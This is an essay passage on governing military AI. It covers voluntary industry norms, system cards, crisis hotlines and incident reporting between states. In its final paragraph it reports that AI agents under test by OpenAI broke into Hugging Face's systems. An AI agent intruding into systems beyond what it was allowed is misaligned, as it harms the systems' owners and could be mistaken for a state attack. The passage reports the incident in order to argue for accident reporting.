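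Limits on training could still affect armed forces indirectly, because if governments delayed the most capable models, militaries would get them later too. But these limits would restrict only what companies build, and would leave every existing model available for target analysis.

### Norms for companies

Khotcholava (2026), in UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. Companies do have the relevant knowledge. For example, a defence ministry cannot meet its duty to audit a model's data if the company kept no usable records.

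A voluntary framework would probably work best for things that both companies and armed forces have reason to want, such as documented tests, a warning before a model changes and an honest list of known failures. It would be much less effective at ruling out particular uses, as Anthropic's experience shows. The code of conduct for private military companies became effective when large customers wrote it into their contracts, but the Pentagon currently writes the opposite condition into its AI contracts.

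Companies could also help governments reassure each other. At a workshop on this question held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, participants proposed crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, joint red teaming and "system cards", documents in which a developer describes what a model can do and how it was tested. In the workshop proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) argue that companies must take part because they, not governments, develop most of these models. Companies also share safety research more readily than the methods that make their models powerful. A rival's officials can already read public system cards, but they have no similar access to most weapons tests.

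But a public card may describe the wrong model. Claude Gov lacked some of the commercial version's safeguards, so a foreign officer who read only about the commercial version would misjudge what the Pentagon had. A supplement for military versions could help by listing which safeguards differ and who tests each new model, without revealing what the military asks.

The Fudan analysis adds that governance should address how states use AI and communicate in a crisis, as well as the safety of companies' models. A Chinese university has some interest in turning attention to the Pentagon, but the point is sound, because a company that documents its model perfectly may still have no influence over an officer who approves 300 targets a day.

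Reporting accidents is a more promising task for companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the evaluator METR reported that August. If the agents had broken into a rival government's networks instead, that government might have taken the intrusion for a state attack. The company's engineers would be the first to know that it was an accident. A useful norm would have them tell their own government within hours, so that officials could send a warning through something like the new US–China incident channel. Neither the US nor China has said whether that channel covers accidents by private companies.
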